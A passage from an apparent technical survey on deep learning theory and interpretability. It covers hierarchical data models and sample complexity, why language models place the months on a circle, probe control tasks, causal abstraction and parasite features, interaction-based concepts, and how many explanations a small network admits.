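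The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. It also copies the original's attention weights for each prompt, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. (Whether a trace like this amounts to understanding the model is a question for a later section.)

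A transformer could answer this prompt with or without a feature for Texas. A theory that explains why training produces such features has to include claims about the data.

### Classes, features and synonyms

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied artificial data generated by their Random Hierarchy Model. Each class can be represented by any of m strings of s high-level features. Each high-level feature can in turn be represented by any of m strings of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no string represents two different classes or features. Strings that represent the same class or feature are synonyms. In a picture, the class might be "dog", a high-level feature might be a head, and the many arrangements of ears, eyes and nose that make a head would be synonyms.

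A toy version with two levels and two classes is small enough to write out. It has four spellings per class and two per feature, whereas the experiments use the same number for classes and features.

| Symbol | Spellings |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | XX, XY, YZ, ZY |
| Class 2 | XZ, YX, YY, ZX |
| X | ab, ca |
| Y | bb, ac |
| Z | cc, ba |

One example of class 1 is abac, which comes from picking XY and spelling X as ab and Y as ac. There are 32 possible inputs, 16 in each class. The learner sees four letters and a class label, but never X, Y or Z.

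Suppose that the learner counts how often each opening pair of letters goes with each class.

| Opening pair | Inputs in class 1 | Inputs in class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 4 | 2 |
| ca | 4 | 2 |
| bb | 2 | 4 |
| ac | 2 | 4 |
| cc | 2 | 2 |
| ba | 2 | 2 |

The pairs ab and ca have no letter in the same place, but their counts are identical because both stand for X. Grouping the pairs by their counts recovers X, Y and Z. If the learner then replaces each pair with its symbol, it has to sort only eight strings of two symbols instead of 32 strings of four letters. If there are more levels, it can repeat the procedure on the new symbols.

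Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues proved it for a network with one hidden layer that sees only the opening pair and has a separate input unit for each possible pair. The first-layer weights all start equal, and the output weights are random and stay fixed. Take a hidden unit with output weights a₁ and a₂ for the two classes. After one step of gradient descent, its weight from a pair μ has changed in proportion to

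a₁[N(μ,1) − N(μ)/2] + a₂[N(μ,2) − N(μ)/2]

where N(μ,1) and N(μ,2) are the numbers of training examples in each class that begin with μ, and N(μ) is their sum. With all 32 inputs as training data, the change is a₁ − a₂ for both ab and ca, a₂ − a₁ for both bb and ac, and 0 for both cc and ba. The hidden layer now responds identically to synonyms and, in general, differently to pairs with different meanings.

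### How many examples the hidden layers need

With limited data, the counts are noisy. One experiment used three levels, eight classes and eight features at every level. Each class and higher-level feature had eight spellings, each made of two features. An input was then eight symbols long, and there were 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

If an opening pair carried no information about the class, each class would account for one in eight of its appearances. The random rules shift this share. There are 8³ = 512 ways to go from a class down to an opening pair and 64 possible pairs, so about eight lead to each pair. A random count of about eight typically varies by √8, or 35%, and this variation provides information about the class.

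Among P training examples, a given pair and a given class occur together about P/512 times, so the relative sampling error is about 1/√(P/512).

| Training examples | Typical signal | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 35% | 35% |
| 40,960 | 35% | 11% |

The two are equal at 4,096 examples, which is one in 4,096 of the possible inputs. With n_c classes, the general formula for this crossover is

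P* ≈ n_c mᴸ

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy has levels. The number of training examples needed to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing closely followed the formula. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), which extends the model, reports that the constant multiplying the formula is about one for convolutional networks.

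They also replaced every pair in an input with a random synonym and measured how much each layer's hidden representation changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. A ratio near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the representation as much as switching to an unrelated input, and a ratio near 0 means that it changes almost nothing. In the network with eight of everything, the second layer and those above it became insensitive to the lowest-level synonyms, the third layer and those above it became insensitive to the next level's synonyms, and so on. The insensitivity appeared at about the same number of training examples for every level, which was also when the test error fell.

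Each layer here is "more abstract" than the one before it in the exact sense that it discards one more level of information about which spelling an input used and keeps what the spelling stood for.

### Why correlations do the explaining

The hierarchy alone does not explain this success. Cagnetta and colleagues also built hierarchies without the correlations, by choosing rules that make every pair, at every level and position, equally common in all classes. With two symbols, this task is PARITY. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing on these hierarchies, particularly with more than two symbols, even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs.

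The correct answer is still a composition of two-variable functions in the same tree, so the theorem by Poggio and colleagues about compositional functions and depth shows that suitable deep networks can represent both versions of the task. But networks learn only one version from a few thousand examples. The theorem doesn't distinguish that version from the other because it covers both, while the correlation between small pieces of the input and the class differs between them.

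Correlations help only if the network can use them. With the normal data, the number of examples that deep networks in the lazy regime needed grew exponentially with input length, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. In tests on two-level hierarchies, networks with one hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

The evidence from natural images is much weaker. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the paper assumes three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks need a number in that range, but the range is wide, and the assumed values are reasonable guesses because nobody can directly count the synonyms for a feature such as a dog's head.

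### From class labels to the next word

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, without class labels. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) extended the theory to this task in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*. The network has to predict the last symbol of a string from all the others, so the relevant correlations are those between symbols.

Two neighbouring symbols that come from the same low-level feature have a strong correlation. Symbols that have only a more distant ancestor in common have a weaker one. A small training set reveals only the first kind, and a larger one also reveals the second. For pairs, 32 symbols and eight synonyms, their formulas give these approximate values:

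| Earlier symbols the network can use | Training examples needed | Symbols that could still come next, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 340 | 9 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 |
| 7 | 1,400,000 | 1.7 |

Each new level takes 64 times as many examples as the one before, where 64 is the square of the number of synonyms. The test loss of trained transformers fell in steps near the predicted training set sizes. No one could have predicted these steps from a capacity theorem for the same transformers, because the architecture was the same at every training set size.

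Cagnetta and Wyart tested a related prediction on real text, using lines of Shakespeare and Wikipedia articles. If a model can see only a certain number of earlier tokens, more data should stop helping once the training set is large enough to reveal correlations over that distance. They found that the improvement did level off, at a training set size that depends on the context length and can be calculated from the correlations in the text. This supports the link between correlations and how much data is useful, but it does not show that the models represented a tree of hidden features.

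Phrases in real sentences also vary in length, so a reader of English has to work out which words form a phrase as well as what the phrase means. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each symbol expand into either two or three lower-level symbols. The string abc may then be a single group, or the group ab followed by the start of another. With three levels, sentences have between 8 and 27 symbols, and the same sentence can have several valid trees.

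They designed an algorithm that still recovers the rules. It first measures how pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols correlate with the sentence's class. It then subtracts from each triple the part of the correlation that comes from pairs inside it, groups the strings that have similar correlations, and repeats the procedure one level up. From the algorithm, they derived the number of examples needed for a grammar with a vocabulary of v symbols at each level:

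P* ≈ (2/p₂²)ᴸ⁻¹ v m₃ m₂ᴸ⁻¹

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol expands into two, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol spellings per symbol. The formula has different consequences for different grammars. If only one in v of the possible strings is a valid spelling, P* grows as v², so doubling the vocabulary takes four times as much data. If a quarter of the possible strings are valid and there are three levels, it grows as v⁵ and doubling the vocabulary takes 32 times as much.

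Convolutional networks matched both predictions, and transformers matched the first. On the three-level grammar, a network with separate filters for pairs and triples needed far fewer examples than a transformer, but the number grew with the vocabulary in the same way. The data therefore seem to determine how the number of examples needed grows, while the architecture changes that number by a constant factor.

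Parley and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes an algorithm other than gradient descent, and that the match in sample sizes is indirect evidence that networks do something similar. The task is again to classify whole sentences. All branches of the tree have the same depth, which rules out recursion that puts one clause inside another. The networks were small and trained on artificial grammars, and nobody has yet tested this version on a large language model.

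### Why the months form a circle

The Random Hierarchy Model explains why a network treats two spellings as the same. It explains less about how a network arranges different concepts relative to one another, because the model's random rules don't systematically place any concept between two others. Language models do arrange some concepts this way. Their hidden representations of the twelve months form a circle, and those of historical years form a curve.

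Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often words occur near each other. They start with word embedding models such as Word2Vec, which give each word a single vector. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. The quantity

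Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Karkada and others had shown in 2025 that training Word2Vec is approximately the same as choosing word vectors whose products wᵢ·wⱼ are as close as possible to Mᵢⱼ. The solution uses the strongest modes of M, much as the linear network of the last section learned the strongest modes of its table of animals and plants.

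This already gives a simple account of linear directions. Suppose that only two yes-or-no attributes, royalty and gender, affect which words occur together, and that they do so independently. Write r = ±1 and g = ±1 for a word's attributes. Up to a constant, M then has approximately the form

Mᵢⱼ = αrᵢrⱼ + βgᵢgⱼ

for some positive α and β. The vectors (√α r, √β g) have exactly these products. "King" and "queen" differ only in the second coordinate, and so do "man" and "woman", so the four words form a parallelogram and king − man + woman = queen. Korchinski and others worked out the general version in 2025.

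Months need a different assumption, which is that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the interval between two months. January and March, for example, should be as closely associated as June and August. Write C(d) for the value of M at an interval of d months, counted around the year. To find the modes, number the months from 1 to 12 and multiply M by a wave that rises and falls once a year:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ₁ cos(2πi/12), where λ₁ = Σ C(d) cos(2πd/12)

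The sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d). So the wave comes out unchanged except for the factor λ₁, and this makes it a mode of M. The same is true of the sine wave, with the same factor. The coordinates of month i along these two modes are therefore

√(λ₁/6) × (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

These are twelve equally spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. Waves that repeat two, three or more times a year are also modes, each with its own strength.

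The symmetry produces waves, but the circle stands out only if the slowest wave is the strongest, which happens when C falls off gradually. If C(d) = e^(−d/3), the once-a-year waves have strength 2.03 and the twice-a-year waves 0.53. After we subtract the average of the twelve vectors, the circle accounts for about 60% of the remaining variation between months, and the next pair of waves accounts for 16%. The faster waves add ripples to the circle.

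Years do not wrap around, so their modes are waves on a line with two ends, and together they form an open, rippled curve. The theory also explains why a weighted sum of a few coordinates can recover a year from its representation. Adding up waves of increasing frequency can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Halving the theory's bound on the squared error takes about twice as many modes for years, and about four times as many for places on a map, which have two coordinates.

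### Testing the circle in Wikipedia and in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues measured these statistics for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia. For months and years, the values of M depended mostly on the interval between the two dates and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. They estimated the rate of decline from the text and used it to predict the shape of the embeddings. The predictions closely matched word embeddings from Wikipedia and the hidden representations of months and years in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. In word embeddings, Gemma and a separate text embedding model, the strongest modes for the 48 contiguous American states varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts.

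Some of the deviations have recognisable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years are not interchangeable with others. Gemma reads a year digit by digit, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. Gemma's strongest mode for the states separates their names by number of tokens, and Karkada and colleagues left that mode out of the comparison.

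A harsher test removed the evidence that the derivation uses by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months in the Wikipedia statistics to the chance level, so that M was 0 for every pair. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In a smaller version of the test, ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

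The explanation does not require the months to occur near each other, as long as many words depend on a common hidden variable, the time of year. In a simplified model, the seasonal modes grow stronger as the number of seasonal words increases. Removing the associations among the twelve months changes only 144 entries of M, so with enough seasonal words it hardly affects the strongest modes.

A capacity theorem could confirm that a transformer can place the months on a circle or in alphabetical order along a line. The theory predicts which arrangement appears, using text statistics that researchers can measure without examining the network's internals. The evidence is less direct for language models than for word embeddings. Nobody removed anything from Gemma's training data, so we know that its arrangement of the months matches the predicted shape, but not that these particular statistics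 caused it. According to Karkada and colleagues, the arrangement of hierarchical concepts, such as animals and kinds of animal, still lacks an explanation of this type.

The co-occurrence theory does not involve layers either, so it does not describe how a network uses context to separate a word's meanings. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" is out of place on the circle because "may" is also a verb and each word has only one vector. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that it is about months, the months' representations become increasingly circular from layer to layer. Some computation in those layers uses the context to separate the month from the verb.

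## Explanation methods that can fit almost any network

Researchers have to examine Gemma's hidden layers to find out how it distinguishes the month of May from the verb "may", and many of their tools have adjustable parameters of their own. A flexible enough tool can match nearly any network to nearly any explanation, much as a large enough network can fit random labels. A good match may therefore reflect the tool's flexibility more than how the network works.

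### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a network's hidden representation. Suppose a linguist suspects that a language model represents parts of speech. She runs sentences through the model and records the hidden representation h of each word. Keeping the model's parameters fixed, she then trains a linear probe, softmax(Ah + b), to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. If the probe predicts accurately on new sentences, h contains information about parts of speech.

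But the probe's accuracy may come mostly from what the probe itself learned. "Canary" is almost always a noun, so a probe that can recognise the word can memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "canary" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help a probe with this control task, because the tags are random. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

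They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally on the real tags. In a second task, predicting which word another word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Linear probes also have a lot of capacity. If each hidden representation has 1,000 numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on 1,001 words, unless their representations all lie on one hyperplane.

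The control can also reverse a conclusion about the network. A linear probe reads parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but the probe's selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to identify.

Other researchers objected to the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the task rewards pure memorisation and is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. A probe can memorise a word's tag only if the representation h identifies the word, so the representation contributes as well.

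Researchers still use controls of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a check on probes, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with random directions as well as random labels. But even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in a layer. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the hidden representation and check whether the output changes.

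### Swapping one variable between two sums

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Roughly, the network does so if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Take the addition of two-digit numbers. A proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, works out a carry (1 if their sum is above 9, otherwise 0), and adds the carry to the tens digits. An interchange intervention tests whether a network has such a carry:

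1. Run the algorithm on a base input, 38 + 25, but give the carry the value it has for a source input, 41 + 16. The carry is now 0, so the algorithm outputs 53 instead of 63.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden representations in some layer.
3. In the base representation, replace the part that supposedly holds the carry with the same part of the source representation. Then run the remaining layers.
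4. Check whether the network outputs 53 too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. This test looks much stricter than a probe because the network has to make the particular mistake that the algorithm predicts, such as answering 53 for 38 + 25.

The carry need not be stored in a single unit, because a network can mix several variables in each unit, as the eight-weight network did after a rotation. An alignment map φ undoes this mixing. Researchers apply φ to the hidden representation h, swap one or more entries of φ(h), and use the inverse, φ⁻¹, to turn the result back into an ordinary hidden representation. They usually find φ by distributed alignment search, which keeps the network fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. The search therefore fits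 φ to the same answers that the explanation predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case where this worked with a simple map. A network takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". The proposed algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a network built by hand for this task, each pair has two hidden units that hold the result of its comparison. An earlier study found no such group of units in a trained network, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal variables that passed the swap test.

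### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed every one-to-one function and proved that the test then excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- In every layer, different inputs have different hidden representations.
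- In every layer, there is a hidden representation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For any algorithm that solves the same task, there is then a φ that makes every swap succeed.

In the carry example, every sum has its own hidden representation, so φ can put the carry in one entry and use the others to identify the sum. Swapping in a different carry then creates a combination that no real input produces, such as "38 + 25 with carry 0". The inverse map can send this combination to any unused point, so we can choose one where the network outputs 53, for example right next to the representation of 20 + 33. This works even if the network never computes a carry, because φ is another lookup table, like the staircase that approximates x² without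 multiplying.

The second assumption is essential. The counting network for exclusive or, from the first section, gives (1,0) and (0,1) the same hidden representation, so no map, however flexible, can recover from that layer which of the two inputs was on. Large transformers rarely discard information this completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact real numbers, a transformer with random weights satisfies the assumption with probability 1.

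Their experiments dropped the theorem's fifth assumption. They trained small invertible neural networks to serve as φ. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex of these maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

They also used a language task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tried four sizes of the Pythia language model, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet they could match the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect before any training. The map φ evidently computed the answer itself, just as the larger probes learned the random tags themselves. The untrained model only had to preserve enough of the sentence for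 φ to find the answer, and to have, for each name, some hidden representation that made it output that name.

For the 410-million-parameter model, they repeated the test at several points in training. A map with eight layers fitted the model almost perfectly throughout, even though the model began to master the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

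The practical result is weaker than the theorem in two ways. One algorithm for the object task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. The language maps also did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not reveal this problem. A map that had located the model's own variable for word order should also work with new names.

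### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of admissible maps. In their small example of what can go wrong, a circuit compares the first pair of objects and then computes the final answer directly from all four, without comparing the second pair. The second comparison would give "same" exactly when the first comparison and the final answer match, so a one-to-one relabelling can turn the circuit into one that has a variable for the second comparison. However, setting this variable requires rewriting part of the original circuit's wiring, because no single value in that circuit corresponds to it.

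They think the choice of maps should depend on what we want from the explanation, especially on whether it helps to predict behaviour in new cases. Many researchers use linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, searches for an algorithm's variables in a small linear part of the hidden representation. Linear maps are a reasonable choice because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use whatever a linear map finds.

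Allowing only linear maps still assumes something about how the network stores information, which is part of what researchers want to learn. If a network stores a variable in a curved arrangement, a linear map may miss it, and a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that are not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way out of it. Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, while Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

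### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which the gender of the subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural ("the man is", "the woman are").

A hidden representation might consist of two numbers, (g, n), where g records the subject's gender and has no effect on the output, and n makes the verb plural when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the network correctly continues both with "is". Suppose we replace the component of "the man" along the diagonal direction between g and n with that of "the woman". The two subjects differ by 2 in g, and the swap adds half of that difference to each number. The representation of "the man" moves to (0, 0.5), and the network outputs "are". The reverse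 swap, from "the man" into "the woman", leaves the verb singular. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the network's output depends only on n.

The map has combined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and another that controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first direction. They also prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

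They then found such features in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this map made the absurd grammar rule appear to hold. In Llama 3.1 8B, it aligned the carry in two-digit addition, which rotations alone had failed to do. A high score might have convinced many readers, because a model could plausibly compute a carry.

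Two further checks suggest that the model does not use this feature. When the researchers moved the hidden representation around in the two-dimensional space found by the map, the direction that distinguished sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions could be perfectly aligned. They also removed the two-dimensional space, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions also made practically no difference. The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the feature.

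The trace from Dallas to Austin is less exposed to this problem because its features came from a model trained to reproduce activations, not to output "Sacramento" after a swap. Sutter, Yao and colleagues still speculate that similar methods could merge unrelated directions into one feature.

### Interactions between words

Another method skips the hidden layers and studies how a network's output changes when parts of the input are masked. Write v(T) for the output when only the parts in the set T remain visible. The interaction of a set S is

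I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of parts in S.

Suppose a network rates how positive a phrase is. It gives 0 when both words of "not good" are masked, −0.2 for "not" alone, 1 for "good" alone and −1 for the whole phrase. The interaction of the two words is

−1 − (−0.2) − 1 + 0 = −1.8

The two words have individual effects of −0.2 and 1, and their interaction has an effect of −1.8. Together these add up to the output, −0.2 + 1 − 1.8 = −1. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, describe research that interprets such interactions as concepts, because the −1.8 appears only when both words are visible.

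The interactions always add up to the network's output. An input with n parts has 2^n possible maskings and 2^n interactions, and the outputs on the masked inputs determine the interactions and vice versa. This is also true for an untrained network, or if the outputs are replaced with 2^n random numbers. Exact agreement with the output is therefore not evidence of concepts, and Li and Zhang themselves raise the possibility that I(S) is "just a mathematical transformation".

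Sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions are large, could distinguish one network from another, since not every function has it. For example, if PARITY is applied to ten ones and masking replaces a bit with 0, the interaction of any k bits is (−2)^(k−1). All 1,023 nonempty sets of bits then have nonzero interactions, and the largest in magnitude is −512, even though the output is always 0 or 1.

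Li and Zhang trained networks on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, counting an interaction as salient if it was more than 5% as large as the strongest. Many interactions recurred across inputs. In a network that classifies shapes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" in all five examples they show. They did not expect to find transferable concepts in a few extreme cases, such as networks that had collapsed into nearly linear functions.

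### What the sparsity theorem proves

There is also a theorem, from the same line of research, that a network has relatively few sizeable interactions if three conditions hold:

- The high-order derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs are zero, which excludes interactions among very many parts.
- The network still works on partly masked inputs, and is more confident when less of the input is masked.
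- Its confidence does not fall sharply when parts are masked.

PARITY violates the second condition because its output alternates between 0 and 1 as more bits become visible. The first condition needs care with ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, and their interactions come from the kinks.

When the conditions hold, a few interactions are enough to predict the outputs for exponentially many maskings. This is a real finding about the function, because it could have been false.

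The same line of research describes training in two phases. In the first, the network loses most of the complicated interactions from its random start, while simple ones remain. In the second, it gradually learns interactions among more and more parts, and tends to start overfitting. One would expect noise to produce the complicated interactions seen at the start. An interaction among ten parts is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If these were independent random numbers of about 0.1, the total would typically be √1,024 × 0.1, or about 3.2.

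Calling the interactions symbolic concepts inside the network goes well beyond this evidence, because every number in the theory is computed from the network's outputs on masked inputs. Two networks with the same outputs have the same interactions, whatever their hidden layers do. For instance, we couldn't use the interactions to distinguish the plain network from the stretched one.

The result also depends on what replaces a masked part. Li and Zhang use zero for handwritten digits, the average value for tables and some images, and the centre of the whole shape for three-dimensional objects. The two small networks for exclusive or show how much this can matter. Here are their interactions for the input (1,1):

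| Value of a masked input | Difference network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| ½ | −1 | 0 |

Replacing inputs with 0 gives both networks the same interaction. Replacing them with ½, the average if 0 and 1 are equally common, gives one network a "concept" that combines the two inputs and the other network none. The interaction measured with either replacement does not describe what the hidden units do.

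People also choose the parts. The shape dataset came with labels for wheels, handles and frames, and the analysis treated each labelled region as a single input. The analysis could find combinations of wheels and frames, but it could not show that the network itself divides a motorbike into these parts.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without a flexible map, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to check explanations exhaustively instead of stopping at the first good one.

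They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that pass the swap test. Many algorithms compute exclusive or. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, and another checks whether only the first or only the second is on. They tested only two candidate algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

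Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits may differ by a single connection that hardly matters, and a network can contain two working circuits because it computes the answer twice. Both circuits are then real, and the mistake would be to present either one as the whole mechanism. Logic gates are also easy to fit when the task has only four basic inputs. But the algorithms still conflict, since a perfect score for one did not rule out the other.

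Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. If an explanation only has to predict what a network does, or help someone control it, several may be equally good, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation has to identify the steps the network takes, the current tests are too weak. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

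### When two explanations are the same

Some of these explanations may be the same explanation in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this criterion, the two algorithms for exclusive or are different, because each network lacks information that the other algorithm requires. The difference network's hidden layer is the same for (0,0) and (1,1), so it does not record whether both inputs are on. The counting network records this but cannot distinguish (1,0) from (0,1).

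Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. Given two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit for the task. They then test whether each variant's hidden representations are closer to those of the network it came from or to those of the other network. Representations are close if a linear formula converts one set into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, variants should be closer to their original network only about half the time, which gives a score close to 1. If variants are always closer to their original network, the score is 0.

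They first tested the score on networks whose methods they knew. They wrote six transformers by hand, each using a different method to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the methods sort the list and two look for duplicates. Scores were high between variants of the same method, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, and averaged 0.01 between sorting methods and those that look for duplicates.

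On the task with Juana and Kristi, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of the models' circuits had found the same division. If the score is reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times its size.

The score does not identify the shared algorithm, and it depends on knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a network with six hidden units, so a part that is irrelevant to one circuit may be essential to another. Networks that share an algorithm can also get a low score, because they can store the same variables in different ways, as the elephant in the hidden layer showed.

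## What counts as understanding a trained network

Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 ways to interpret a network with six hidden units. Whether that is a problem depends on what an explanation is for, which researchers have never agreed on. In *Interpreting Deep Learning*, Charles (2018) compared theories of deep networks to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot, because physicists saw physics in the networks and wavelet experts saw wavelets. Charles did not object to multiple interpretations as such. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, has at least three derivations, which suit people with different mathematical backgrounds, but engineers can check all three because they know exactly what the filter does.

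### Three levels, and a chip that people already understand

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the parts that carry out those steps. For the small transformers that learned modular addition, the three levels are roughly the sum modulo 59, the rotations or averages of points on circles, and the weights.

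Knowing one level does not give us the others. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience can get from the lowest level to the higher ones. They applied these methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran video games. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary only for Donkey Kong. It would be a mistake to call these the Donkey Kong transistors, because they carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

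Their standard is that a method should first succeed on a system we already understand. Sun and Toneva partly met this standard by testing their score on six transformers they had written by hand. The chip example also calls for caution when interpreting the effects of removing units from image networks, since a unit that the network needs to recognize ski resorts need not represent anything about them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers still lack general rules for inferring mechanisms from such results, a problem that neuroscientists have faced repeatedly.

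### Understanding the recipe

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording proposed a different standard, that understanding a network may mean understanding its architecture, objective and learning rule. A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that the code is far easier to understand than the weights, which may not compress into any account a person could follow.

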